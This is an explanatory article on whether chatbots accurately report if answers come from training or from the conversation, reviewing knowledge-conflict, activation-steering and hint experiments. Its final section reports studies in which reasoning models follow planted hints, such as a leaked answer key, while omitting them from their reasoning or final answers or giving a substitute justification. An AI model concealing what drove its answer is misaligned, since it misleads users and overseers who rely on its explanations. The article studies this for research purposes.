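# Training or conversation: how well chatbots report where their answers come from

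## How an answer draws on training and on the conversation

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a large language model, a program that takes in text and computes which piece of text is likely to come next. That computation uses the model's weights and its context. The weights are billions of numbers that training sets and an ordinary conversation doesn't change. The context is all the text that the chatbot's software gives the model for the current reply. Users who ask a chatbot where it got an answer often want to know which of the two was responsible. They nearly always get a source report, a statement that the answer came from training, an uploaded file or a website. The model generates this report the same way it generated the answer, by continuing the text, and this process doesn't guarantee that the report matches what produced the answer.

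### Weights and context

During training, the developer's software has the model predict each next piece of a vast amount of text and adjusts the weights a little to improve each prediction. Because "The capital of France is" appears many times in that text, the model predicts better if its weights favour "Paris" as the next word. *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, a lesson for users from Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes the facts a model can recite as a side effect of learning to predict text.

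Researchers call what a model learns in training parametric knowledge, because it is stored in the model's parameters, or weights. According to Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, no single parameter encodes a fact, and recall arises from patterns of activity spread across the network. Such knowledge is therefore hard to correct, and Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, notes the significant cost of retraining. It is also incomplete. When Brink and colleagues tested three models of seven to eight billion parameters on names taken from Wikipedia passages, the models could supply roughly half of the names without the passage. Later stages of training add habits such as answering a question instead of continuing it, following instructions, and relying on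 a document that someone has supplied.

The context includes more than the conversation on the screen. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a documentation page for programmers, counts everything in the request: the system prompt (standing instructions, usually from the company that runs the product), every earlier message, documents and images, the results of tools such as a web search, and the definitions of those tools. Many products also search a collection of documents for passages relevant to the user's question and add them to the context, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The software sends all of this to the model again at every turn.

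Much of the text in a conversation is hidden from the user. Anthropic's illustration of a session with Claude Code, its programming tool, begins with a system prompt of 4,200 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and the comment "You never see it." Before the user types anything, the session also includes 680 hidden tokens of notes that Claude wrote in earlier sessions and 280 about the user's computer and working directory.

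Features sold as "memory" work the same way. Claude may write down a user's preference, and the software puts that note into the context of a later conversation, before the first message. For ChatGPT, OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail among the things that can shape a reply. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process that writes memories from past chats without the user having to ask. In one of its examples, a user asks what to buy for "my underwater photography setup", and ChatGPT names the user's camera, housing and strobes, which the message doesn't mention. The model got these details from text in the context, as it would from a pasted document, and not from training. Chats can affect the weights only if OpenAI uses them to train later models, which it may do for personal accounts unless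 the user turns the setting off. ChatGPT can show a list of "Sources" beneath a personalised reply, but OpenAI cautions that the list may not include everything that shaped the reply.

### One question and three documents

In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) asked four openly available models simple factual questions, each preceded by a one-sentence document. They told the models to use the document if it was relevant, even if it conflicted with their own knowledge, and otherwise to answer from that knowledge. They then asked each model to name the source of its answer by choosing "context" for the document or "knowledge" for its own knowledge. The pattern for the question "What is the capital of France?" is as follows.

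| Document | Answer | Source report |
|---|---|---|
| "The capital of France is Paris." | Paris | context |
| "The capital of France is Tokyo." | Tokyo | context |
| "The capital of Canada is Ottawa." | Paris | knowledge |

The table is weak evidence that the reports are accurate, though they look sensible. Its rows are schematic examples from a pool of 155 candidate facts. The researchers wanted clean starting points for later interventions, so they kept only runs in which both the answer and the report matched their expectations. In nearly every condition, 92 to 100 per cent of runs qualified. With irrelevant documents, only 81 to 82 per cent of the smallest model's runs did, mainly because it sometimes refused to answer. For the Paris document, the researchers expected the report "context", but it is harder to say whether that report is correct.

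### Support, dependence and use

"Where did this come from?" can mean three different things, and the Paris document gives each a different answer.

Saying that an answer comes from the context can mean that the context supports it. Anyone can check this by comparing the answer with the document. The 2023 paper *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* calls such a source corroborative and points out that it stays valid whichever model produced the output. The Paris sentence would support "Paris" equally well if a person had given the answer. A source can also support a false answer, as the Tokyo sentence fully supports "Tokyo".

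Asking where an answer came from can also mean asking whether it would change if the document were absent. Testing this requires running the model again. The 2023 paper called training documents contributive if they bring about an output. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to the context, where a contributive source is one that causes the model to generate a statement. For France the result is known in advance, because Afendulev and colleagues included a fact only if the model answered correctly with filler in place of an informative document. Removing the Paris sentence therefore leaves the answer "Paris" unchanged, while removing the Tokyo sentence changes it from "Tokyo" to "Paris".

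An answer can also depend on a passage that doesn't support it. For example, a model might misread the sentence about Canada and answer that the capital of France is Ottawa. Nothing in the context would support that answer, but the model would not have given it without the sentence. Cohen-Wang and colleagues have this kind of misreading in mind when they argue that looking for supporting passages is not enough.

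Dependence comes in degrees as well. A model writes one token at a time, and for each it computes a probability for every candidate, given all the tokens before it:

p(next token | context, question, answer so far)

The weights determine the function p, and the context supplies part of what p is conditioned on. A document can shift the probability of an answer without changing the answer. In an invented example, the Paris sentence raises the probability of "Paris" from 0.90 to 0.99, which increases its natural logarithm by about 0.1. The Tokyo sentence raises the probability of "Tokyo" from 0.001 to 0.90, which increases its logarithm by about 6.8. Someone who looks only at the final word sees no effect in the first case and a different answer in the second.

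The remaining meaning is whether the computation used the document. It must have for "Tokyo", because the model does not give that answer without the document. In general, if removing a document changes the answer, the document played some part in producing it. If the answer stays the same, the document may still have played a part. With the Paris sentence present, the model may have copied the word from the document, recalled it from the weights and ignored the document, or drawn on both. The last possibility is plausible, since Brink and colleagues cite work by Zhao and colleagues in which the two kinds of knowledge travelled through largely distinct circuits and existed side by side, without one simply suppressing the other. *Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) bases its formal test of influence on removal, and says the test measures "dependence, not internal reliance".

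The report "context" for the Paris document is correct if the user was asking whether the document supports the answer, but wrong if the user was asking whether the answer depends on the document. If the user was asking what happened in the computation, nobody can tell from the conversation alone whether the report is correct.

Researchers sometimes conflate these meanings. *Lost-in-the-Later* (2025) defines contextual knowledge as content that the context entails and parametric knowledge as all other output. By that definition, "Paris" is contextual however the model produced it, and the garbled "Ottawa" is parametric even though the model took it from the page. Researchers can conveniently apply the definition by comparing texts, but it labels output by source when it measures only whether the context supports that output.

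### What the model keeps while it answers

Studying use directly requires looking at what the model stores as it processes text. Text passes through a stack of layers (32 and 36 in the two smaller models that Afendulev and colleagues used). At each layer, the model computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. In a step called attention, it compares a later token with the keys of earlier ones and blends their values, giving more weight to those whose keys match best. Attention only runs backwards, so a question can pick up information from a document that comes before it, but the document's stored keys and values stay the same.

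The software stores in the KV cache the keys and values of the tokens it has already processed, so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token.

Afendulev and colleagues explain that the same question can leave different entries depending on which document the model processed first. Two conversations may both contain "What is the capital of France?" and "Paris", but the numbers stored for those words differ because one conversation began with a sentence about France and the other with a sentence about Canada. When the user then asks for the source, the model can attend to the document, the question, its own answer, and any trace of the document in the entries for the question and answer. Its report could in principle draw on any of these, or on a guess about what such an answer is usually based on.

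### Why "training or conversation" is often a false choice

For the Paris document, asking which of the two sources supplied the answer assumes that only one did. When the context and the weights both support the same answer, the two sources overlap. Either would have been enough alone, so neither was necessary. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) give a programming example in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*. A passage of documentation correctly states that a command works in version 1 of a software library, but the model may already have that fact in its weights. A method that scores passages by the effect of removing them may then rate this one near zero. A low score can therefore mean either that the passage was irrelevant or that the model already knew its content, and the two cannot be distinguished from the score alone. Discarding the passage because of its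 low score would be a mistake, because a reader who wants to verify the answer needs it.

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, observe that the collections from which chatbots retrieve passages often cover the same material as the training data. A model can then recall an answer entirely from its weights that agrees with the retrieved passage in every detail, and no reader could tell it from an answer taken from the passage. A match between an answer and a document is therefore poor evidence that the model relied on the document. Brink and colleagues avoided this problem by building cases where only one source was available. If a model could recall a name, they deleted every mention of it from the passage, and if it could not, they left the mention in. The two sources are seldom separated this way in real conversations.

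The choice between training and conversation is also misleading because even an answer taken from the context depends on training. "Tokyo" is a clear case of borrowing from the context, but training is what lets the model parse the sentence, recognise it as an answer to the question, and follow it instead of answering "Paris". Augenstein notes that models often ignore context that conflicts with what they learned in training. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) found that a model's resistance to a contradicting document correlated with how often the fact had probably appeared in its training, as estimated from monthly Wikipedia page views. If so, a model should be less likely to accept a false sentence about France than one about an obscure film director. The apparent authority of a claim also matters, and *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026)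 examines how it affects whether the model follows the claim.

Instructions also affect whether a model answers from a document or from its training. Afendulev and colleagues kept the false document in place and changed only the instruction, warning the model that the document might be wrong and telling it to favour its own knowledge. For at least 77.9 per cent of the facts with one of the smaller models, and 48.4 per cent with the other, the answer changed from the document's value to the remembered one, and the model's report of its source changed to match. In those runs, the word "Paris" came from the weights, but the model used it because of an instruction in the context, which it followed because it had been trained to follow instructions. The reply as a whole therefore came from both training and the conversation, and the question of its source becomes manageable only when narrowed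 to a particular piece of content, such as the name of the city.

### How a source report can be wrong

The simplest error is to present information from the context as knowledge from training. A model would make this error if it answered "Tokyo" because of the document but attributed the answer to its training. So would a chatbot that tailored a recommendation to a stored memory and called it general advice. Zhou and colleagues call it an omission when a source report leaves out information that the answer depended on. The opposite error is to credit the context with knowledge from training. A model would make this error if it was given the sentence about Canada, answered "Paris" from training and cited the document. Zhou and colleagues call it a false attribution when a report credits information that the answer did not depend on.

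By that standard, which some would find harsh, "context" is a false attribution for the Paris document too, even though the document supports the answer. The case for the standard is that a user who reads "from your document" may conclude that the model added nothing of its own, when it would have given the same answer without the document and so is a second, independent source for it.

A chatbot may also name a source that does not exist, such as an article nobody wrote or a page that the file does not contain. This can happen even when the chatbot has been given good documents. Brink and colleagues point to earlier work in which models frequently invented citations even though the retrieval step had found the right material. They add that retrieval gives a model evidence but does not guarantee that the model will use it.

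Reports about training face an additional difficulty, because training changes a model's weights but normally doesn't record which text changed them or when. A sentence like "The capital of France is Paris" will have appeared in many documents, each of which moved the weights a little. A chatbot that reports knowing this "from training" may be right about the general source, but if it reports having read the fact in an encyclopedia, it is making a reasonable guess based on where such facts usually appear. Researchers have tried building source identifiers into a model so that it can say where a fact came from, but Brink and colleagues observe that this takes substantial changes to the model's architecture.

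A model can more easily trace an answer to the context than to its training, since a document in the context usually remains there to reread and quote. But parts of the context can disappear between an answer and a question about it. When a long conversation nears the size limit, the software may have the model write a summary and continue from that, and Anthropic warns that the summary can omit details. On some older Claude models, according to Anthropic's documentation, the software also removes the reasoning that the model wrote before its earlier replies, so if the user asks on the next turn where an answer came from, the model has to reply without that reasoning.

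## Conflict experiments: which source supplies the answer

To judge whether a source report is correct, we need to know where the answer came from. With the documents about France, only the Tokyo sentence made this easy, because the document and the weights supported different cities. Researchers call this a knowledge conflict and create it deliberately to find out which source supplies a model's answers. Most of these experiments never ask the model for its source, but they establish what a correct source report would have to include, namely which of the two answers the model gave and, in the later work, what led it to give that one.

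### How the experiments work

An experimenter first asks the model a question without giving it a document, a condition called closed-book. The model's answer counts as its knowledge even if it is false, for example that Paris is the capital of Italy. *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source* (2024) gives two reasons for this convention: researchers usually can't see the training data, and they want to learn what the model produces by itself.

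The experimenter then supplies a document that contradicts the closed-book answer and repeats the question. If the model gives its earlier answer again, the answer came from the weights. If it gives the document's answer, the answer came from the context. Researchers usually summarise the outcomes as a memorisation ratio:

M = f_m / (f_m + f_c)

Here f_m is the number of questions on which the model kept its closed-book answer, and f_c is the number on which it switched to the document's answer. If a model kept its answer on 30 questions, switched on 60 and gave a third answer on 10, its ratio would be 30/90, or 33 per cent.

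The ratio leaves out the ten other answers, and in practice there can be many such answers. In *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, questions with contradicting passages. About 27 per cent of its answers matched its memory, 43 per cent matched the passage, and the remaining 30 per cent did not exactly match either. A low ratio is also ambiguous because, as *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) points out, the model may not have known the original answer, in which case the document had nothing to override.

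### From swapped names to coherent documents

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, made contradicting documents by replacing the answer in a passage with another name, date or number. On questions similar to its training examples, their question-answering model tended to give the substitute when the original answer was a person, place or organisation, and the original when it was a date or number. When text replaced a number, the model gave the original at least 83 per cent of the time. On questions unlike its training examples, it gave the original much less often.

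Edits like these can leave a passage visibly incoherent, and a model may ignore the passage for that reason. Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, tried to make the edits more realistic by using alternative answers from existing datasets. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, showed how much the editing could affect a model's answer. When they edited a passage so that it called London the capital of the USA but still mentioned the Washington Monument, ChatGPT answered Washington D.C.

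The researchers then used newly written passages instead of edited ones. Eight models each answered questions closed-book and wrote out the background to their answers. For each question, the researchers picked a rival answer and had ChatGPT write a passage supporting it. If a model named Demis Hassabis as chief scientist of Google DeepMind, it would then read a fluent passage saying that Jeff Dean held the post. A separate model checked that each passage supported its answer. The researchers also showed each model the background it had written and dropped the question if the model changed its answer, since the model evidently didn't hold the fact firmly. On PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and other entities, models changed their answers in 2.3 to 16.6 per cent of cases in this check.

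The earlier result reversed when the passages were coherent. The table gives memorisation ratios on PopQA for four of the eight models, by the number of passages for and against the model's own answer.

| Model | 0 for, 2 against | 1 for, 1 against | 2 for, 2 against |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.7% | 43.0% | 63.3% |
| GPT-4 | 8.9% | 65.4% | 75.4% |
| PaLM 2 | 15.8% | 56.8% | 53.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 2.6% | 58.4% | 65.1% |

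The models nearly always gave the passages' answer when every passage contradicted their own. Xie and colleagues infer a strong "confirmation bias" from the much higher ratios when a supporting passage was added to the contradicting one. The middle column is weak evidence for that, because a model with no bias would score about 50 per cent and ChatGPT scored 43. The last column is better evidence, as all eight models scored above 50. The order of the passages also mattered. Llama 2 7B kept its own answer 33.3 per cent of the time when the supporting passage came first and 82.8 per cent when the contradicting one did, while GPT-4 hardly changed. A full account of where Llama's answer came from would therefore have to include the order of the passages, which users are unlikely to ask about.

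These models are several generations old, so their exact percentages are a poor guide to current products. The correction to the 2021 picture has held up better. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Su and colleagues in which most models answered from their training in fewer than 10 per cent of examples.

### Recall and copying

In a conflict, two processes inside the model lead to different answers. Recall retrieves a stored fact about the subject, so the model must have learned that fact in training. Copying repeats a word from earlier in the text, and it works just as well for subjects that were absent from the training data.

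Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, treated the two mechanisms as rivals and traced how one comes to dominate the final prediction. They converted the model's intermediate states into scores for candidate words to see how strongly different parts of the network favoured each answer. They also altered the attention between chosen positions in the text, and for some positions this effectively controlled the strength of a mechanism. In other work from 2024, Jin and colleagues looked for the attention heads responsible (separate attention operations that run side by side in a layer). Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, report that switching off some of those heads effectively controlled which answer appeared, whereas the interventions by Ortu and colleagues worked only to a limited extent in both directions.

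Attention heads may not be this specialised in every model. In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) reproduced the main findings, including the specialised heads, on two older models, GPT-2 and Pythia 6.9B, but found far less specialisation in the newer Llama 3.1 8B. Someone who checks a chatbot's account of its sources by watching a few known heads might therefore not find equivalent heads in another model.

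### A direction that switches the source

Minder and colleagues studied how a model chooses between the two answers, which the heads promoting each answer don't explain. They gave Llama 3.1 8B a false statement ("The capital of France is London"), an instruction to either ignore the context or rely only on it, and the question. They trained the model on such examples and gave it credit only when it answered correctly under both instructions.

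Because the two prompts differed only in the instruction, the researchers could copy activity from one run into the other and see what changed. Copying the attention outputs of layers 12 to 16, at the last token of the prompt, was enough to switch the answer from London to Paris or back. The context's answer had a low probability until after layer 24, so the earlier layers seem to encode which source to use, and the later ones seem to retrieve the answer.

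The researchers then looked for this choice in the residual stream, the running list of numbers to which each layer adds its output. They found a single direction u in that list, after layer 16, that they could set by hand:

h′ = h − (u · h)u + c u

The formula replaces the component of the state h along u with a chosen amount c. With the instruction deleted from the prompt, c = 6 should make the model answer London and c = −6 Paris. This gave the right answer in both settings for 83 per cent of examples, against 95 per cent when the model had the written instruction. The same direction worked on 73 per cent of examples in the version of Llama that had never been trained on the task, so the training did not create it. The researchers found similar directions in Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. The method works best when the context states the answer outright, and less well when the model has to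 take further steps from a false premise, such as working out (5 + 1)/2 after reading that 5 + 1 = 8.

Other researchers steer with sparse autoencoders. A single number inside a model usually helps represent many unrelated concepts, so changing it has side effects. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites the model's state as a sum of a few items, called features, from a much larger dictionary. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) describes the basic method, which is to add a multiple of one feature's vector to the state. Zhao and colleagues use a group of features. They sorted conflict runs by whether the model had followed the passage or its memory, and kept the features whose activity depended most on that choice. To steer towards memory, they subtract features that were more active when the model followed the passage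 and add those that were more active when it followed its memory.

On questions with swapped answers, steering Llama 3 8B towards memory this way raised its share of memory answers from 27 to 48 per cent. Steering it towards the passage raised its share of passage answers from 43 to 78 per cent. All the methods the researchers compared were worse at steering towards memory than towards the passage. When the researchers subtracted the unwanted features and added nothing, the model stopped producing either answer, so the features don't simply switch it from one source to the other.

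### Whether unedited models use such directions

If editing a model's internal numbers changes its answer, those numbers can influence which source it uses, but an unedited model may choose in some other way. In *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, Shih, Winnicki and Cao test for this by varying how authoritative a false claim sounds. One prompt reads, "The grass is definitely purple," while a paired prompt attributes the same claim to an unverified rumour. The model then completes a sentence about the colour of grass, and the researchers check which of twelve colours it scores highest. Qwen2.5 7B, an open model from Alibaba, followed the context on 90 per cent of the high-authority prompts and 14 per cent of the low-authority ones.

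The researchers found a direction for authority by subtracting the model's average state under low authority from its average state under high authority, using only prompts in which the context and the model's memory agreed. Because these prompts contained no conflict, the direction cannot simply record which source the model followed in a conflict. Steering by adding the direction to low-authority prompts raised context-following from 14 to 76 per cent, and subtracting it from high-authority prompts lowered context-following from 90 to 6 per cent.

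Their stricter test inserts only values that occur in unedited runs. For each pair of prompts, they measured how far the state lies along the authority direction s, a number they call z. They then gave the low-authority prompt the value from its high-authority partner and left the rest of its state alone:

h′_low = h_low + (z_high − z_low) s

They also made the opposite swap and repeated both swaps at eight layers, letting the model recompute everything downstream after each edit. If the direction plays no part in ordinary runs, the swaps should have no effect.

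The swaps closed 68 per cent of the gap between high- and low-authority prompts in Qwen, 56 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B and 30 per cent in OLMo 2 7B. Swaps along random directions had almost no effect. These percentages add the effects of the two swaps, so a model's behaviour on the two kinds of prompt would be the same at 100 per cent and completely reversed at 200 per cent. Halving the figures gives the average effect of one swap, so the direction accounted for roughly 15 to 34 per cent of the influence of authority. The evidence that this direction is special is much stronger for Qwen than for the others. Its effect was 2.9 times that of the best control of one kind in Llama and 2.2 times in OLMo. Compared with another kind of control, its effect was 1.2 times as large in Llama, and the difference in OLMo was marginal.

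Swapping values along up to four directions at once in Qwen raised the share of the effect recovered from 33 to 84 per cent. However, directions built from shuffled authority labels often recovered as much or more, so the added directions affect the choice of source but have no clear connection to authority.

Next they tested whether the finding carries over to questions about what objects are made of. A direction learned from colour questions closed only 9 per cent of the gap on materials, compared with 57 per cent for one learned from materials. The values exchanged along the direction transferred better. When the researchers kept the materials direction but inserted values measured on colour prompts, they closed 68 per cent of the gap. A control that broke the link between those values and authority closed 8 per cent.

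The last experiment used facts about states and countries. A direction in the model's internal state, learned in one domain, distinguished high from low authority in the other almost perfectly, yet swapping values along it changed context-following by at most 3.8 percentage points. Each swap changed only one layer, so repeating it across layers might have had a larger effect. Still, information can be clearly present in a model's internal state and have little influence on the answer, so finding it there doesn't show that it caused the answer.

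A chatbot's report that "I followed the document" can be correct but incomplete. When Qwen answers that grass is purple, the word came from the document, but Qwen might well have answered "green" if the same claim had been labelled a rumour.

### What in training favours one source

Whether a model tends to favour documents or memory depends on its training data. In *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on invented biographies, so the researchers controlled every fact. The models learned the birth date, birth city, university and degree subject of 50,000 people. The researchers then tested whether the models could recall these facts, whether they could answer from documents about 50,000 other people, and which source they followed when a document contradicted what they had learned.

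When each training document described a person once, the model learned to recall facts but not to take them from a document. When documents repeated their facts in different words, it learned both, because it could predict the second mention from the first. But when a document contradicted its memory, the model gave the document's answer, even for facts it could recall with near certainty. To imitate the errors in ordinary text, the researchers changed 1 per cent of the values in the earlier paragraphs. That was enough to make the model switch to answering from memory in these conflicts as its recall improved.

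By the end of training, the model gave the right answer about an unfamiliar person from a document only 31.5 per cent of the time. When the training data was changed so that some people appeared very often and most appeared rarely, as on the web, the figure rose to 84.0 per cent, because the model still had to use the text for the many people it couldn't recall. When its memory and the document conflicted, it came to favour memory for the most frequent 5 per cent of people and the document for the rarest 5 per cent. It sometimes followed the document about a rare person even though it could recall the fact without one, so an answer taken from a document doesn't show that the model lacked the knowledge.

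Saved versions of Pythia from successive points in its training also preferred context early on and drifted towards memory later, and larger Pythia models ended up favouring memory more strongly. Instruction tuning, the later stage that teaches a model to follow requests, reversed this preference. Pythia 6.9B kept its own answer in 87 per cent of conflicts before tuning and 18 per cent afterwards, while the figure for OLMo 7B fell from 55 to 21 per cent. This probably helps explain why the chat models that Xie and colleagues tested followed coherent passages so readily.

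*Context-Parametric Inversion* reports that, under conflict, reliance on documents rises early in instruction tuning and then gradually declines. This is compatible with the increase Kim and colleagues found, because they compared their real models only before and after tuning, and a model can finish above its starting point but below its peak. They also found that further training on consistent documents made their small models rely more on context, while training on inconsistent ones made them rely more on memory. Two chatbots can therefore treat the same uploaded file differently because of their training, which a user can't tell from the file or the conversation.

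### When the sources agree

Every result so far depends on the two sources giving different answers. *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models* lists conflict as one of four relations between a document and the knowledge a model has from training. A document can also support that knowledge, complement it or be irrelevant to it. When someone asks a chatbot about an accurate article on a subject its training covered well, the two sources overlap a great deal, with little conflict.

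Tao, Hiatt and colleagues (2024) studied this case in *When Context Leads but Parametric Memory Follows in Large Language Models*, using nine models and 200 Wikipedia topics. They gave each model up to 50 short factual sentences, asked it to tell them about the topic, and split its reply into single facts. As in *Lost-in-the-Later*, they counted a fact as contextual if the supplied sentences entailed it. With longer contexts, roughly 70 per cent of the facts were contextual and 30 per cent parametric.

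The smaller share is more informative. GPT-4o was given four sentences about the Boeing 717 and added that the aircraft seats up to 117 passengers, a number it must have recalled or made up. It also said that the aircraft has two engines, but that fact was in the sentences, so the model could have either copied or recalled it. The researchers had checked that the models produced similar content without any context, to show that the context did not conflict with what the models had learned in training. The 70 per cent therefore measures only how much of the content the document supports, and how much the models took from it is unknown.

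Swapping the accurate document for a false one would not show how much the model relied on its training and how much on the accurate document. Zhao and colleagues found that a simple classifier could detect, from activity in a model's middle layers, whether a passage contradicted what the model had learned in training. A false document thus puts the model in a different internal state from a true one, and the model may not rely on the two sources in the same proportions.

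## Hint and citation experiments: what models leave out or credit wrongly

In the conflict experiments, researchers infer the source of an answer from the answer itself and seldom look at how the model explains it. Other researchers change what the model is given and compare its explanation with what they changed. Some plant a hint in the prompt and check whether the model mentions it. Others alter the documents the model can cite and check whether its citations still point to where the answer came from.

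### The same question with and without a hint

Many current models write a chain of thought, a passage of step-by-step reasoning, before they answer. A reader may not find the answer's source there, because the text may leave out things that influenced the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Turpin, Michael and colleagues, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), added biasing features, such as an answer attributed to an authority, to reasoning tasks. The features changed the models' answers, but the chains of thought never mentioned them.

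In later experiments, researchers ask a model the same multiple-choice question twice, first without a hint and then with a hint that points to one of the options. They count only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option, because in those cases the hint seems to have made a difference. The acknowledgment rate is the share of those cases in which the model's reasoning acknowledges the hint.

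Chen, Benton and colleagues tested six kinds of hint on two reasoning models, which are models trained to produce long chains of thought, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25 per cent of the answers it switched, and DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese model, did so in 39 per cent.

Young then gave 12 open models the same six kinds of hint, worded more explicitly. The 498 questions came from two exam-style collections, and every hint pointed to a wrong answer. Five of the six kinds of hint were pieces of text.

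| Hint | What the prompt tells the model | Switched answers | Acknowledged (judge) | Acknowledged (phrases, then panel) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier answer | It chose this option in a previous conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Professor | A Stanford expert believes this option is right | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata | Tags on the question give this option as the key | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
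| Grader | The automatic grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Stolen key | Unauthorised access to the key revealed this option | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The last two columns apply different tests to the same reasoning. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4, assessed whether the chain of thought said the answer depended on the hint. The other method accepted any chain containing a telltale phrase and sent the rest to a panel of three models. Reasoning such as "the professor thinks it is B, but let me work it out" could pass the phrase test but fail the judge's. This probably explains the wide gap for the professor hint, which models mentioned almost every time but presented as their reason only about half the time. A reader of such a chain learns that the professor's opinion was in the prompt, but not that the answer depended on it.

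Over all five hints, models acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of cases according to the judge and 82.6 per cent according to the other method. Models differed even more, from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and size explained almost none of the difference. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent, nearly twice the figure from Chen and colleagues. To explain the gap, Young suggests that the hints were easier to notice, the judge was more lenient and the model may have changed in the meantime. No single percentage describes all reasoning models, though all 12 failed to acknowledge the hint in a sizeable share of cases.

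The sixth hint gives a rough idea of how much of this is noise. It added no text and only moved the target option to first place, and 186 of nearly 6,000 answers switched. Young ran each question only once without a hint, so some of those switches may be chance variation on hard questions. If all 186 were, a similar number of the 650 switches for the earlier-answer hint might also be chance. The models would have had no influence to acknowledge in those answers, so the true acknowledgement rate for that hint could be nearer 50 per cent than 35.5.

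### Mentioned in the thinking, missing from the answer

A user who sees only the final answer learns much less. In a companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched the thinking and the final answer separately for words related to the hint. Of 10,506 answers that followed a hint, 55.4 per cent had them only in the thinking, 32.4 per cent in both places, 11.8 per cent in neither, and 0.5 per cent only in the final answer. Zhou and colleagues found that when a model is trained to acknowledge influences in its reasoning, the acknowledgment doesn't carry over to the answer, so this training doesn't close the gap.

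On an anatomy question, for example, Step-3.5-Flash correctly reasoned that the right main bronchus is wider, shorter and more vertical than the left, which made option A correct. It then noted that the answer key listed C and chose C instead, and its entire final answer was "C".

Bare letters like this account for most of the omissions in the models with the highest rates. The prompt told the models to select exactly one answer, so a single letter is a reasonable reply, and it leaves out the anatomy as well as the hint. The 55.4 per cent is a fair measure of how little the final answer reveals, but it overstates how often a model explains its answer and leaves out the hint. The word search is also crude, because its list includes common words such as "source" and "evaluation" and it misses paraphrases.

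Some final answers give another reason in place of the hint. When asked about diabetic patients with urinary catheters, DeepSeek-R1 found support for option B in its thinking but answered D, the hinted option. Its final answer argued that these patients produce more dilute urine, which leaves fewer minerals to encrust the catheter. Young did not find that argument anywhere in the thinking. A user would reasonably assume that the model chose D based on medical knowledge from its training, when it actually chose D because of the hint.

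### What a missing mention shows

An explanation that leaves out a decisive hint is incomplete, but the omission alone doesn't show that the model was hiding anything. Young suggests that training could produce such omissions without any intent. Developers usually reward reasoning models for correct final answers, so a model can learn to use whatever helps in its thinking and present a tidy result, with no penalty when the two differ. Consistent with this, Chen and colleagues found that when such training made models exploit hints more often, the models still mentioned them less than 2 per cent of the time.

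Young also quotes a line from the thinking of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, as direct evidence of planned suppression. The line does show a plan to omit something, but that something is the statement that option D is false, not the hint. The stated reason, "to avoid confusion", has nothing to do with concealing a source.

A missing mention also doesn't show that the model had access to the cause. The experimenters know that the hint changed the answer because they have seen the answers with and without it. The model sees only one of the two prompts, so it can reread the hint but can't see how it would have answered without it. With the reordered options, there is no hint sentence to reread. Lack of access is a poor explanation for the omission in the anatomy answer, though, because the model had already mentioned the answer key in its thinking when it wrote "C".

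One objection to these experiments is that no explanation can list every influence, and some hints may be too trivial to mention. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that an explanation that omits a hint is often incomplete rather than unfaithful. They sampled many explanations for each question and estimated how often at least one in a set of k would mention the hint. For a hint from a professor, with k = 16, the estimate was close to 90 per cent for Google's small Gemma 3 4B but below 50 per cent for two other models. For hints in metadata or black squares, extra samples hardly raised the estimate, so incompleteness seems to account for some omissions better than others.

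The 90 per cent is also less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose a model mentions the hint in 13 per cent of its explanations, independently each time. The chance that at least one of 16 mentions it is

1 − (1 − 0.13)^16 ≈ 0.89

A user reads one explanation, not 16, and would find no mention of the hint in 87 per cent of them.

The main reply to the objection is that the paired design counts only cases where the hint changed the model's answer. A professor's opinion, for example, counts only if the model chose a different answer once the prompt included it. A user who suggests an answer needs to know whether the model would have given it anyway. Brevity doesn't explain the omissions well either, since Chen and colleagues found that chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it. The reply is weaker for the order of the options, which few readers would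 expect an explanation to discuss.

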